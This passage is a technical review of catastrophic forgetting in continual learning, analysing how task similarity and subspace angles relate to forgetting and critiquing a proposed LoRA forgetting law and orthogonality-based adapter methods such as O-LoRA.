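This is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and peaks at 45 degrees, where it equals 0.25. They report half as much because they average over both tasks. This result depends on the limit on the length of the weight vector. With opposite labels at 30 degrees, the shortest vector that fits both tasks has length 3.9, so F can reach 2.61.

Doan and colleagues had earlier concluded that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound on forgetting that uses only the smallest principal angle. In their counterexample, task 2 consists of task 1's only example plus a new, perpendicular one. The smallest angle is 0 degrees and the upper bound is 0.25, but actual forgetting is zero because task 2 includes task 1's example.

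The most harmful angle also depends on how often the tasks repeat. If the model alternates between two tasks, training on one per round, worst-case forgetting after k rounds is largest when sin²θ = 1/k. That angle is 45 degrees after one pass through both tasks (k = 2) and about 13 degrees after ten passes (k = 20). It shrinks because nearly identical tasks start with little forgetting, but each further round removes only a little of it.

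With more than two tasks, a model may forget a lot even when no pairwise angle suggests it will. Evron and colleagues construct long sequences in which each task is close to the one before it, yet the model forgets almost everything. A small version has ten tasks with inputs at angles from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 10, and the label for each is the sine of its angle. One weight vector of length 1 fits all ten. The squared error on task 1 is 0.03 after task 2 and 0.76 after task 10. The eight tasks in between cause this forgetting, since the first and last inputs are perpendicular and a model that learned only those two tasks would have forgotten nothing.

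### Similar inputs and similar outputs

Experiments on neural networks have also found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) first report two results that seem to conflict. They trained an image classifier on ten kinds of animal from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy on them fell by 8.9 percentage points after it learned ten other animals and by 18.3 points after it learned ten kinds of artifact, so the more similar task caused less forgetting. When the first task mixed animals and artifacts, the pattern reversed. Learning new artifacts reduced accuracy by 23.3 points on the old artifacts and by 20.6 points on the old animals. That difference is within the reported margin of error, but experiments on smaller images showed the same reversal.

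Their explanation relies on how similarly the network represents the two tasks' images. A network that has only learned to tell objects apart represents animals and objects similarly. Both possible second tasks are then very similar to the first, and the closer one causes less forgetting. A network that has learned to classify both animals and objects represents them differently, so the less similar second task is different enough from the first to cause fairly little forgetting.

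Ramasesh and colleagues varied similarity smoothly by replacing the second task's data with blends of the two tasks' images and labels. Forgetting was worst when the first task made up about 10 to 20 percent of the blend. This experiment cannot separate the effect of similar inputs from that of similar outputs, because blending changes both. Blending also brings back some of the first task's data, which would reduce forgetting by itself.

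Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separates the two kinds of similarity in a linear model. A few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the target outputs of each task. The feature correlation ρa says how similarly the two tasks turn these variables into inputs, and the readout correlation ρb says how similarly they turn them into outputs. If an untrained model has an average squared error of 1 on task 1, the error after learning both tasks is

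ρa² · (1 − 2ρaρb + ρa²)

This is the formula for F with ρa in place of cos θ, averaged over labels with mean square 1 and correlation ρb. It gives the table's same-label column when ρb is 1 and the random-label column when ρb is 0.

The formula shows that, for a fixed ρb, forgetting is greatest at an intermediate value of ρa only when ρb is above about 0.96. Below that, forgetting is greatest when the inputs match completely. If the inputs match completely and ρb is below 0.5, the model ends up worse at task 1 than it was before any training, even when the two tasks' outputs are positively correlated.

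A peak appears much more easily when both similarities rise together. Setting ρa = ρb = c reduces the formula to c²(1 − c²), which is largest at c ≈ 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees. Blending both images and labels also raises both similarities, which may be why Ramasesh and colleagues found a peak in their experiment. Hiratani tested the effects of the two similarities separately on a version of the MNIST digits. Retention stayed high when the second task rearranged the pixels, but fell below chance when it changed the required outputs.

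*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) uses a third kind of similarity. Two small "teacher" networks label random inputs, and a "student" network learns to imitate one and then the other, with a separate output layer for each. Similarity is the cosine between the teachers' input weights, which determine what each teacher responds to. Forgetting was again greatest at intermediate similarity. But both tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, so a metric computed from the inputs alone would show complete overlap for every pair of tasks and could not have predicted the differences in forgetting.

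Lee and colleagues then varied the teachers' features and output weights separately in wider networks. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the teachers had perpendicular features and identical output weights, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the features and output weights were both identical. Learning the same task again with a new output layer temporarily disrupts the old solution, but the student then recovers. Whether an overlap metric appears to predict forgetting could therefore depend on when researchers test the student.

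### An exact formula for interference

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an expression for forgetting that includes the size and direction of the update as well as the old task's inputs. The model turns each input x into features φ(x) and multiplies them by trainable weights. If learning task B changes the weights by Δ, the loss on the earlier task A rises by

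½ ΔᵀΣΔ

Here Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over task A's inputs, which measures how strongly task A uses each feature direction. The expression has the same form as the curvature term in the second-order expansion, but it is exact for updates of any size because the loss is quadratic. In the two-example model, Σ is x₁x₁ᵀ and Δ is (y₂ − y₁ cos θ)x₂, so the formula gives F/2. The factor of one half appears because the loss is defined as half the squared error.

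The result assumes that the features stay fixed during training, that each task has weights that fit it as well as possible, and that training minimises the squared error by gradient descent. Unlike Evron and colleagues, Störk does not require one set of weights to fit both tasks, so the formula also covers tasks that give the same input opposite labels.

Forgetting is zero exactly when ΣΔ = 0, which in this model is Cosentino's condition that the update leaves every old output unchanged. Interference is therefore removable if some update that meets this condition solves task B. In the two-example model, the model can do this at every angle above zero by moving perpendicular to x₁, which leaves its prediction on x₁ unchanged. This step is longer than the step along x₂ by a factor of 1/sin θ, which is 2 at 30 degrees and about 11 at 5 degrees. The forgetting of 2.61 in the table is therefore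 avoidable and results from taking the shortest step. The angle between the inputs is 30 degrees for both steps, even though the forgetting differs.

If the tasks share a direction and require different outputs along it, some loss is unavoidable. With labels 1 and −1 on the same input, ordinary training leaves a squared error of 4 on task 1 and none on task 2, while protecting task 1 leaves an error of 4 on task 2 and none on task 1. The best compromise predicts 0, with an error of 1 on each task. Störk found the same trade-off in a larger linear model, where ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94 and protecting the old task left a loss of 13.94 on the new one.

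The formula matched measured forgetting to machine precision for 160 random pairs of tasks in a linear model. It becomes less reliable when training also changes the features. In the deeper networks that Störk trained, the correlation between predicted and measured forgetting fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Replacing Σ with the old loss's curvature, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones, raised the correlation to 1.00. But estimating that average requires evaluating the old task's loss at several points on the path, and anyone who has the data to do this can retest the old task instead.

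### What zero overlap guarantees

At 90 degrees, F is zero for every pair of labels, so zero overlap is sufficient for no forgetting in the two-example model. It is not necessary, because F is also zero whenever y₂ = y₁ cos θ. In that case the model's prediction on x₂ is already correct, so training on x₂ does not change the weights. At 60 degrees, for example, the labels y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.5 cause no forgetting.

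Reducing overlap without eliminating it can make forgetting worse. Hiratani analyses a method that switches off a random part of the input, chosen separately for each task, which reduces the effective feature correlation. Suppose the two tasks are identical. With all inputs on, the model forgets nothing, and learning task 1 removes all of the error on task 2. With half the inputs off, the squared error on task 1 ends at 0.0625, and learning task 1 removes only 75 percent of the error on task 2. Switching off nearly all the inputs would bring forgetting back towards zero, but would also remove the benefit to task 2 of learning task 1.

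Störk measured this drawback on handwritten digits shown at five rotations, using a network with fixed features. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 71.4 percent with forgetting of 16.3 points. Keeping every update perpendicular to the old tasks' features eliminated forgetting but lowered accuracy to 68.4 percent. A third method protected only the old tasks that had low overlap with the new one and let the others share directions with it. This method reached 77.1 percent with forgetting of 0.2 points. Sharing helped because a rotated digit keeps its label. If the tasks had opposite labels, the same rule would share directions in the cases where forgetting is worst.

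The guarantee for zero overlap also assumes that training changes the weights only along the new task's directions. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, study a simple model that learns its features as well as its outputs. The worst case is again a shared feature that counts for an answer in one task and against it in the other. If the two tasks use separate features, the new task's gradient does not change the old ones, but weight decay can still weaken them. In the two-example model with y₁ = 1 and perpendicular inputs, shrinking the task 1 weights by 10 percent during task 2 would lower the prediction on x₁ to 0.9 and cause forgetting of 0.01.

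## A proposed law linking subspace angle to forgetting in LoRA

In the linear models above, the same angle between two tasks can go with no forgetting or a great deal. Steele (2026) nevertheless proposed a single formula for forgetting in LoRA adapters:

F = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

Here θ is the smallest principal angle between the two tasks' gradient subspaces, and the constants α and β are fitted to measured forgetting. If α is positive, forgetting grows from β at 0 degrees, where the subspaces share a direction, to α + β at 90 degrees, where they are orthogonal.

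Steele tested the formula on synthetic tasks and on two pretrained models with LoRA adapters. ViT-Base, an image classifier, learned the CIFAR-100 pictures as a sequence of tasks, and RoBERTa-base, a language model, learned tasks from GLUE, a benchmark for understanding English. The experiments on real data used three to five random seeds and only 8 to 10 task pairs. The correlations between the angle term, 1 − cos²θ, and forgetting were inconsistent:

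| Data | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-100 task pairs | −0.507 |
| Analysis by layer | 0.525 overall, positive in 6 of 7 layers |

Steele also claims that an adapter's rank hardly affects forgetting when the angle is wide. Across ranks, forgetting varied by about 0.8 percent of its mean on synthetic tasks and by 10 to 19 percent on the real benchmarks. Steele therefore describes this rank-invariance as holding only in some settings.

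### Which way the law points

The fitted α is positive, so the formula predicts the most forgetting for orthogonal tasks. This contradicts the usual argument, which Steele also accepts, that low overlap reduces forgetting. Projecting each new gradient away from the old tasks' gradients drives cos²θ to zero and 1 − cos²θ to one, where the formula gives its largest value. Steele incorrectly writes that projection drives 1 − cos²θ to zero.

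Steele likewise credits orthogonality for the zero forgetting of separate adapters, one per task, but the formula predicts the most forgetting when subspaces are orthogonal. Separate adapters avoid forgetting at any angle because training a new adapter leaves the old ones unchanged, and each task uses its own adapter.

The contradiction affects Steele's practical advice. Steele recommends monitoring angles during training, but a wide angle predicts more forgetting under the formula and less under the argument for projection. Steele also recommends using O-LoRA mainly when tasks are similar. O-LoRA penalises overlap between adapters, but under the formula forgetting is lowest for similar tasks, and widening their angle from 30 to 90 degrees would raise the angle term from 0.25 to 1.

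In an appendix, Steele acknowledges the apparent paradox and explains that geometry gives the law its form while the data determine its direction. Steele attributes the positive α to more diverse tasks also being harder and more easily forgotten. But if α can take either sign, the formula fits forgetting that rises or falls with the angle. The theory then cannot predict which of two task pairs will show more forgetting until someone has measured forgetting on similar pairs.

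### The step from cos θ to 1 − cos²θ

The derivation starts from the second-order expansion of the old task's loss. Let g be the old loss's gradient, D the update made by the new task, and M the largest curvature of the old loss. The gradient g lies in the old task's subspace. If D lies in the new task's subspace, the angle between g and D is at least θ, which gives

F ≤ |g||D| cos θ + ½M|D|²

This bound is sound, up to higher-order terms, and it falls as the angle widens. The next line of the proof replaces it with

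F ≤ (M|D|²/μ)(1 − cos²θ) + β

where μ is a lower limit on the curvature and β is meant to cover numerical noise and second-order effects. The new bound rises with the angle, and it does not follow from the first.

A numerical example shows the problem. Suppose the old loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10, the update has length 0.1, and μ is 1. The second-order term is then 0.05. The table compares the two bounds, first with β equal to that term and then with a larger β:

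| Angle | Bound in cos θ | Bound in 1 − cos²θ, β = 0.05 | Bound in 1 − cos²θ, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 60° | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 90° | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

At 0 degrees, an update in the direction that increases the old loss fastest raises it by exactly 0.15, which violates the second bound if β is 0.05. The second bound holds at every angle if β is at least 0.15. But the first bound allows at most 0.15 at any angle, so β alone is then enough to limit forgetting, without the angle term.

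The proof also assumes that a strongly convex loss, one whose curvature never falls below a positive constant μ, has a gradient norm of at most 1/√μ. Strong convexity does not imply this bound. For example, the loss w² has a curvature of 2 everywhere, but its gradient, 2w, grows without limit.

A more careful treatment of the curvature term does give a squared cosine. If the old loss curves only along directions in the old task's gradient subspace, the curvature term is at most ½M|D|²cos²θ, which is largest when the subspaces share a direction. This agrees with *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, where forgetting reaches its upper bound when the update points along the old loss's most curved direction. So the natural version of Steele's formula has cos²θ in place of 1 − cos²θ, or equivalently a negative α.

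Even the first bound puts its angle in the slope term, which usually matters less than the curvature term. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured the two terms separately in small image classifiers that learned two tasks in turn. In three setups, the networks had learned the old task to an average accuracy of 97 to 99 percent, and its remaining gradient was only 2 to 7 percent as long as the new task's. Measured slope damage had almost no rank correlation with forgetting in two of these setups and a correlation of −0.29 in the third, while the correlations for curvature damage were 0.71 to 0.87. These networks had separate outputs for each task, and they forgot slowly.

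A fourth network reached only 78 percent accuracy on its tasks, and its remaining gradient was 94 percent as long as the new task's. For this network, slope damage became the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.43 against 0.17. A bound based on the angle to the old gradient is therefore most relevant when the model has not learned the old task properly.

### What the synthetic correlation can show

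The correlation of 0.994 comes from gradient matrices with a known angle between them. Steele's appendix describes how to build them. One draws a random orthonormal basis U₁ for the first task and a basis V perpendicular to it, and then sets

U₂ = U₁ cos θ + V sin θ

Each of the two gradient matrices is a basis multiplied by a set of singular values, with noise added. The appendix does not explain how to calculate forgetting from these matrices. The matrices alone do not determine it, because forgetting also depends on the size of the update, the curvature of the old loss and whether the two tasks require the same answers.

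The missing step could determine the result. If the simulation calculated forgetting from a formula that already contained 1 − cos²θ and then added noise, the correlation would show only that the noise was small. If it trained a model on two tasks in sequence and then measured the loss on the first, the correlation would be evidence for the law, but only for the kind of tasks Steele chose.

The two-example linear model shows how much that choice can matter. With seven angles from 0 to 60 degrees, spaced so that 1 − cos²θ increases evenly from 0 to 0.75, the correlation between this term and forgetting is 0.990 if the two examples have the same label. If the second label is random, the correlation with average forgetting is −0.995. It is therefore easy to produce a nearly perfect correlation of either sign from the same angles.

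If V is orthonormal, the synthetic tasks also cannot show that the smallest principal angle is the right one to use, because every principal angle between U₁ and U₂ equals θ before noise. The smallest, largest and average angles are then the same. This construction makes rank-invariance more likely too, because increasing the rank only adds directions at the same angle.

### The task pairs and the layers

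On the CIFAR-100 pairs, wider angles went with less forgetting (a correlation of −0.507), contrary to the law. But the sample is too small to establish the opposite law. Steele notes that a correlation of 0.5 from eight pairs has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9. By a standard approximation, the interval for −0.507 is about −0.9 to 0.3 with eight pairs and −0.9 to 0.2 with ten.

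Kwapong's experiments give an idea of the sample size needed. Kwapong ran all 20 ordered pairs of five tasks with five seeds each, for 100 runs per setup. On clothing images, one of the weaker predictors had a correlation of 0.33, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.48, which establishes the sign but leaves the strength uncertain. Kwapong also warns that runs sharing a task or a seed are not independent, so these intervals are approximate. Task pairs drawn from one sequence also share tasks, so they are not independent either.

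Steele attributes the negative correlation to a confounder, task difficulty. The law assumes that difficulty is unrelated to the angle, but in a pretrained model, tasks with similar representations may also transfer better to each other. However, this confounder would make the correlation between angle and forgetting positive, because tasks at narrow angles should forget less if they transfer better. Removing its effect would push the correlation of −0.507 further below zero. Steele's appendix uses the same association between wide angles and harder tasks to explain why α is positive.

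A confounder could produce the negative correlation only if it increased forgetting on similar tasks. For example, similar classes might be easier to confuse with each other. Steele did not measure difficulty and agrees that a full answer would require controlling for it.

Subtracting an average effect of difficulty from every pair would not isolate the effect of the angle if the effect of similarity changes with task complexity. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared task similarity with forgetting at three levels of complexity, in agents that learn from rewards. At two levels, average forgetting rose as the differences between tasks increased beyond the middle of the range. The third level showed no effect of similarity, although its tasks covered a narrower range of differences. If the effect does change with complexity, researchers would have to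 compare pairs of similar difficulty, and 8 to 10 pairs are too few to divide up that way.

Analyzing each layer separately does not remove the confounding by difficulty, because difficulty is a property of the task pair and is the same for every layer. Steele regards this analysis as a partial answer because the correlation was positive in six of the seven layers with adapters. But the layers are not independent tests, since forgetting is measured on the whole model. Even if they were independent, and each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six of the seven would be positive about 6 percent of the time.

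It is also unclear how the results for layers fit with the result for pairs. If both analyses used the same pairs, and each pair's angle term was the average over its layers, then the term's covariance with forgetting would be the average of the seven layers' covariances. Six of those are positive, so the average could be negative only if the seventh was negative enough to outweigh them. Otherwise, the two analyses must have calculated the angle or selected the data differently. Anyone using the angle as a warning of forgetting would need to know which calculation to trust.

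### A correlation that reverses when the data are split

Steele's analysis of adapter rank has another change of sign:

| Data | Correlation between rank and forgetting | Steele's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All data together | −0.578 | Higher rank helps, but confounded |
| Narrow angles | 0.68 | Higher rank hurts |
| Wide angles | 0.12 | Rank hardly matters |

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose someone trains adapters of rank 16 and 32 on similar tasks and finds forgetting of 4 and 6 percent, then trains adapters of rank 4 and 8 on diverse tasks and finds 13 and 13.5 percent. Forgetting rises with rank in both groups, but the correlation over all four results is −0.73, because the higher ranks happened to be used on the similar tasks, where there was less forgetting.

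Steele is right to treat the pooled figure as confounded. If the two groups cover all the data, the reversal also shows that the ranks were unevenly distributed between them, because two positive trends could not combine into a negative one if each group had the same mix of ranks. Running every rank on every task pair would remove this problem.

Steele estimates from the data that rank stops mattering at about 38 degrees. But the angles between CIFAR-100 tasks ranged from 45 to 71 degrees and those between GLUE tasks from 51 to 68, so a narrow-angle group defined by that threshold could contain only synthetic tasks. Steele uses the two groups to reconcile earlier papers that disagree about the effect of rank, but that explanation requires real tasks at narrow angles.

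Apart from any effect of angles, rank may have mattered little because most of the added directions were nearly unused. Steele measured the effective rank of the gradient matrices, which estimates how many directions carry a substantial part of the gradient. It averaged 1.3 for adapters of rank 16. Including all 16 directions in the subspace can also make the smallest principal angle misleading, because two tasks can have a small angle just by sharing a direction that carries almost no gradient.

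### The comparison with O-LoRA

Nobody trained or selected the models for their angles in the main correlations, so the law's failure on the CIFAR-100 pairs is a proxy mismatch and not a Goodhart failure. Steele also ran one comparison with a method meant to reduce overlap, using adapters of rank 8 on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Forgetting | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 13.5% ± 2.8 | 1.05 radians (60.2°) |
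| O-LoRA | 12.9% ± 2.6 | 1.06 radians (60.7°) |

The difference in forgetting was not statistically significant (p = 0.73). Steele concludes that O-LoRA offers little when tasks are already close to orthogonal. But an angle of 60 degrees is not very close to orthogonal, since its squared cosine is 0.25, well above the level expected by chance for small subspaces of a large space.

The comparison is a weak test of the law because the angle barely changed. The angle term rose from about 0.752 to 0.761, so the formula predicts almost equal forgetting whether α is positive or negative. The change may have been small because O-LoRA constrains the adapter weights, while Steele measured the angle between gradients. A successful test of the penalty would first have to show that the penalty changed the angle.

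The result also doesn't rule out an effect of O-LoRA. The reported p-value matches a test with five runs per method. Assuming five runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.5 percentage points less forgetting with O-LoRA to 3.3 points more. A reduction of 4.5 points would remove a third of the forgetting.

### Where forgetting could rise with the angle

Forgetting could plausibly increase with the angle when tasks agree on their answers. In the two-example model with matching labels, it increases until the angle reaches 60 degrees. Steele's formula could describe a similar setting, where more distant tasks require larger updates and the increase in update size outweighs the decrease in overlap.

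In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) give the strongest theoretical support for the idea that forgetting rises as tasks become less similar. They study a linear model whose second task has the same labels as the first, but inputs randomly rotated within some of the dimensions. The larger the share s of dimensions rotated, the less similar the tasks. They calculate the expected forgetting for the worst-case input data, on a normalised scale.

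The result depends on how many more weights the model has than the data require. With a large surplus, forgetting is s²(1 − s)², where s is the fraction of dimensions involved, and it peaks at 0.0625 when s is one half. With no surplus, forgetting rises steadily as 2s. The same change appeared in simulations with more typical data, where a model with 500 dimensions forgot most when the tasks were least similar and one with 3,000 forgot most at intermediate similarity.

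But this dissimilarity is not a principal angle. When the model has no surplus weights, each task's inputs span the whole space, so every principal angle between the two input subspaces is 0 degrees. Forgetting can then range from 0 to 2 while every angle stays at 0. The result supports a law based on task dissimilarity, and an angle would predict forgetting only where it tracked that dissimilarity.

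The range of angles also matters. In the linear model of Evron and colleagues, worst-case forgetting falls from its peak of 0.25 at 45 degrees to about 0.09 at 71 degrees, and Steele's CIFAR-100 angles lie almost exactly in this range. This gives one reason to expect the negative correlation on those pairs, though the comparison is loose because Steele measured gradients in a deep network and used only the smallest angle. Establishing even a local law would require estimating α on some task pairs and then predicting forgetting on others, including the direction of the trend.

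Bukkapatnam and Karuturi base the training method in *RA-LoRA* on a similar relationship. They report a proof that forgetting is at most C sin²θ, where θ is a principal angle between the new task's gradients and the earlier adapters. This bound has no β term, so it allows no forgetting at 0 degrees. It cannot hold for ordinary training on every pair of tasks, because in the two-example model, two identical inputs with opposite labels have an angle of 0 degrees and a forgetting of 4.

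Their method treats a narrow angle as low interference, so it reuses the existing parameters but projects the new gradients away from the earlier subspace. If the angle is wide, it adds a small new adapter module. On five instruction-tuning tasks with Google's T5-large language model, its average accuracy was 75.5 percent, compared with 72.4 for O-LoRA and 41.9 for ordinary sequential LoRA. It also used 55 percent fewer parameters than O-LoRA. These results support the method more than the bound, because both projection and new modules can protect earlier tasks. Reversing the rule, so that wide angles lead to projection and narrow ones to new modules, would test whether the angle is a good basis for choosing between them.

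## Low overlap as a training target in LoRA methods

O-LoRA, a method from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), trains for low overlap directly. Each new task gets its own LoRA adapter, and a penalty pushes that adapter to be orthogonal to the frozen adapters from earlier tasks. In Steele's comparison, the penalty barely changed the angle between tasks. In other experiments, it raised accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others. One reason is that an adapter can be perfectly orthogonal to the earlier ones and still change the model's answers on old tasks.

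### What the penalty constrains

For adapters of the form BA, Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, write O-LoRA's constraint for a new task t as

AᵢAₜᵀ = 0 for every earlier task i

Each entry of this matrix is the inner product of an old row and a new row, so the constraint makes the two adapters respond to perpendicular input directions. The training loss only penalises the sum of the squared entries, so the overlap becomes small but rarely zero.

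*The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) instead penalises overlap between output directions, using the squared entries of BₜᵀBᵢ. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) describes O-LoRA itself in this form. *Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) writes the constraint in terms of A, but its A is the first factor of the product, which is called B here. Two results for "O-LoRA" may therefore come from different constraints.

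Neither version contains the old task's inputs. The condition for zero forgetting from Cosentino, ΔW·h = 0 for every old feature vector h, does contain them. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Janus-LoRA*, start from the same condition. They show that the permitted update closest to a desired update ΔW is

ΔW(I − P)

where P is the projection onto the space that the old feature vectors span. For an adapter, it is enough that the rows of Aₜ are perpendicular to the old inputs, so that Aₜh = 0.

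The old rows are a partial substitute for the old inputs. Under plain gradient descent, each row of Aᵢ equals its random starting value plus a combination of task i's inputs. But an adapter of rank 8 has only eight rows, and the inputs may vary in many more directions. Chen and colleagues use 50 directions to estimate the space of old inputs. Increasing the number from 25 to 100 improved backward transfer from −7.41 to −4.14 points, so directions beyond the first 25 still mattered.

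### A wrong answer at zero overlap

Heidari and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which every overlap is zero and the output on an old input still changes. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The old adapter is e₁e₁ᵀ, which copies the input's first coordinate to the output's first coordinate. The new adapter is e₂e₂ᵀ, which does the same for the second. Their input directions are perpendicular and so are their output directions, so both versions of the penalty are zero. On the old-task input e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1), the old adapter outputs (1, 0) and the new one adds (0, 1).

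The effect on the model's answer depends on what later layers do with the output. Suppose that both adapters act at full weight, that the frozen base weights contribute nothing, and that the model answers "yes" when the score y₁ − 1.5y₂ is positive. The new adapter moves the score from 1 to −0.5, and the answer changes to "no". The table compares this adapter with two others that overlap with the old one:

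| New adapter | Angle between input directions | Angle between output directions | Output on (1, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | (1, 0) | 1 |
| e₂e₂ᵀ | 90° | 90° | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| 0.5·e₁e₁ᵀ | 0° | 0° | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| e₁(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ | 45° | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |

The update 0.5·e₁e₁ᵀ overlaps completely with the old adapter but cannot change the decision on any input, because it multiplies every old score by 1.5. The update e₁(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ does not change the output on h = (1, 1), because h is perpendicular to e₁ − e₂ and so ΔW·h = 0, but it would still incur an overlap penalty.

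The penalty can also fall while the overlap stays the same. Heidari and colleagues note that their penalty depends on the lengths of B's columns. For the update 0.5·e₁e₁ᵀ, choosing B = 0.5e₁ and A = e₁ᵀ gives a penalty of 0.25 against the old adapter's B. Choosing B = 0.05e₁ and A = 10e₁ᵀ gives 0.0025, although the update and all the angles are the same. Anyone who trains with such a penalty should therefore check the angles too.

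### Evidence in favour of orthogonality

O-LoRA nevertheless improved accuracy substantially in several comparisons. Liu and colleagues report these final accuracies for the T5 language model on two sequences of text-classification tasks:

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7% | 1.4% |
| A new adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4% | 61.2% |
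| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

O-LoRA is best compared with separate adapters trained without the penalty, over which it gained 9.4 points on the short sequence and 8.4 on the long one. *ELLA* (Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found gains of 8.0 and 4.8 points in the same comparison on T5-large. The penalty's benefit on T5 did not carry over to LLaMA-3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, where O-LoRA reached 69.5 percent on the four tasks and a single adapter trained on each task in turn reached 74.9.

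*InfLoRA* (2024) reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on several datasets. The method chooses the new adapter's input directions before training, makes them perpendicular to the old tasks' gradients, and then trains only B. Because those gradients are built from the old inputs, the method nearly satisfies Aₜh = 0. Its results are therefore better evidence for keeping the new adapter from affecting old inputs than for separating adapters from each other.

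Chen and colleagues reran InfLoRA and ordinary LoRA training with the same code. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of 200 kinds of object, split into ten tasks, InfLoRA raised final accuracy from 64.2 to 73.9 percent and improved backward transfer from −21.9 to −6.3 points. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs with drawings and other styles, InfLoRA again had higher accuracy, 72.9 percent against 69.3, but worse backward transfer, −7.4 points against −5.1. These averages imply that InfLoRA had more accuracy to lose, because it had first learned each task to about 79 percent, compared with about 73 percent for ordinary training.

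### Removing the penalty

Heidari and colleagues tested their penalty by removing it. In their system, each task trains its own adapter with the others switched off. At test time, a router estimates which tasks an image could belong to, and the model averages the updates of the three likeliest adapters. They retrained the adapters without the penalty for three orderings of the classes in each dataset:

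| Dataset | With penalty | Without penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.48% | 87.62% | +1.14 |
| ImageNet-R | 70.44% | 69.11% | −1.33 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 86.08% | 86.37% | +0.29 |

Assuming the runs are independent, the changes on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R are each more than four times their standard error. The penalty may really have hurt performance on one dataset and improved it on the other, but three orderings are a small sample.

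The experiment reports accuracy, not forgetting or overlap, so it does not show whether the penalty made the adapters more orthogonal and cannot reveal a Goodhart failure. The old adapters are frozen, so training a new one cannot overwrite them. A new adapter affects an old task's images mainly when the router includes it in the average, or through the classifier that all tasks share. The ablation therefore tests whether perpendicular output directions help adapters work together. The penalty could matter more in O-LoRA, where every adapter acts on every input.

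Another system in the same paper adds all the adapters together. It gives each adapter random orthonormal input directions and trains only B. With 768 input dimensions per layer, two random adapters of rank 8 have an expected overlap score of only about 0.01. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, forgetting was still 12.9 points, and final accuracy on the first task was 55.5 percent. The system with the router had 5.2 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 85.7 percent on the first task.

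Low overlap between pairs of adapters was thus not enough to prevent forgetting, which may be partly because small overlaps add up. By the last task, the 19 earlier adapters together span 152 of the 768 dimensions, and a random new direction has about a fifth of its squared length in that subspace. The two systems also differ in how they combine adapters and classify images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

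### How training misses the constraint

Even a method that aims for ΔW·h = 0 can miss it, because LoRA trains two factors and the condition applies to their product. If A changes by ΔA and B changes by ΔB, the product changes by approximately

B·ΔA + ΔB·A

If a method projects ΔA so that ΔA·h = 0 for every old input h, changing B still changes the old output by ΔB·A·h, which is zero for every ΔB only if A·h = 0. With A = e₁ᵀ and h = e₁, the old output changes by ΔB. InfLoRA avoids this by fixing A in advance. Cosentino's method, PLATE, writes the update as BAQᵀ, fixes B and Q, and trains only A. Its updates cannot leave the permitted space, but PLATE has to estimate that space from the pretrained weights.

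Chen and colleagues measured the size of ΔW·h on old inputs during ordinary LoRA training and found large values, especially in the deeper layers. Their remedy first computes the permitted update for the full weight matrix. It then solves for the changes to A and B whose combined effect comes closest to that update. They tested the parts separately on ImageNet-R in ten tasks, with five runs each:

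| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 64.2% | −21.9 |
| Projection away from the estimated old inputs | 71.8% | −10.1 |
| Corrected changes to A and B, without that estimate | 70.2% | −14.0 |
| Both | 74.4% | −4.4 |

Forgetting was lowest when training both estimated the old inputs and corrected the factors, as the condition predicts. But the correction also helped without the estimate, so some of its benefit must come from something other than protecting the estimated space, such as a change in step size. The complete method adds a loss that keeps new features away from old classes, which raised accuracy further, to 75.8 percent, but worsened backward transfer to −6.1.

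*DevFD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting faked images of faces, offers a different explanation for why O-LoRA forgets. It points out that a penalty does not make the adapters orthogonal from the start, and argues that early training steps disturb the old tasks' subspaces before the penalty takes effect. This argument is incomplete for frozen adapters, because the new task's whole contribution to a layer is the final product BₜAₜ, which is unaffected by a disturbance that training later removes. Early overlap could still cause lasting damage through parts of the model that all tasks share, such as DevFD's adapter for real faces, which keeps training on every task.

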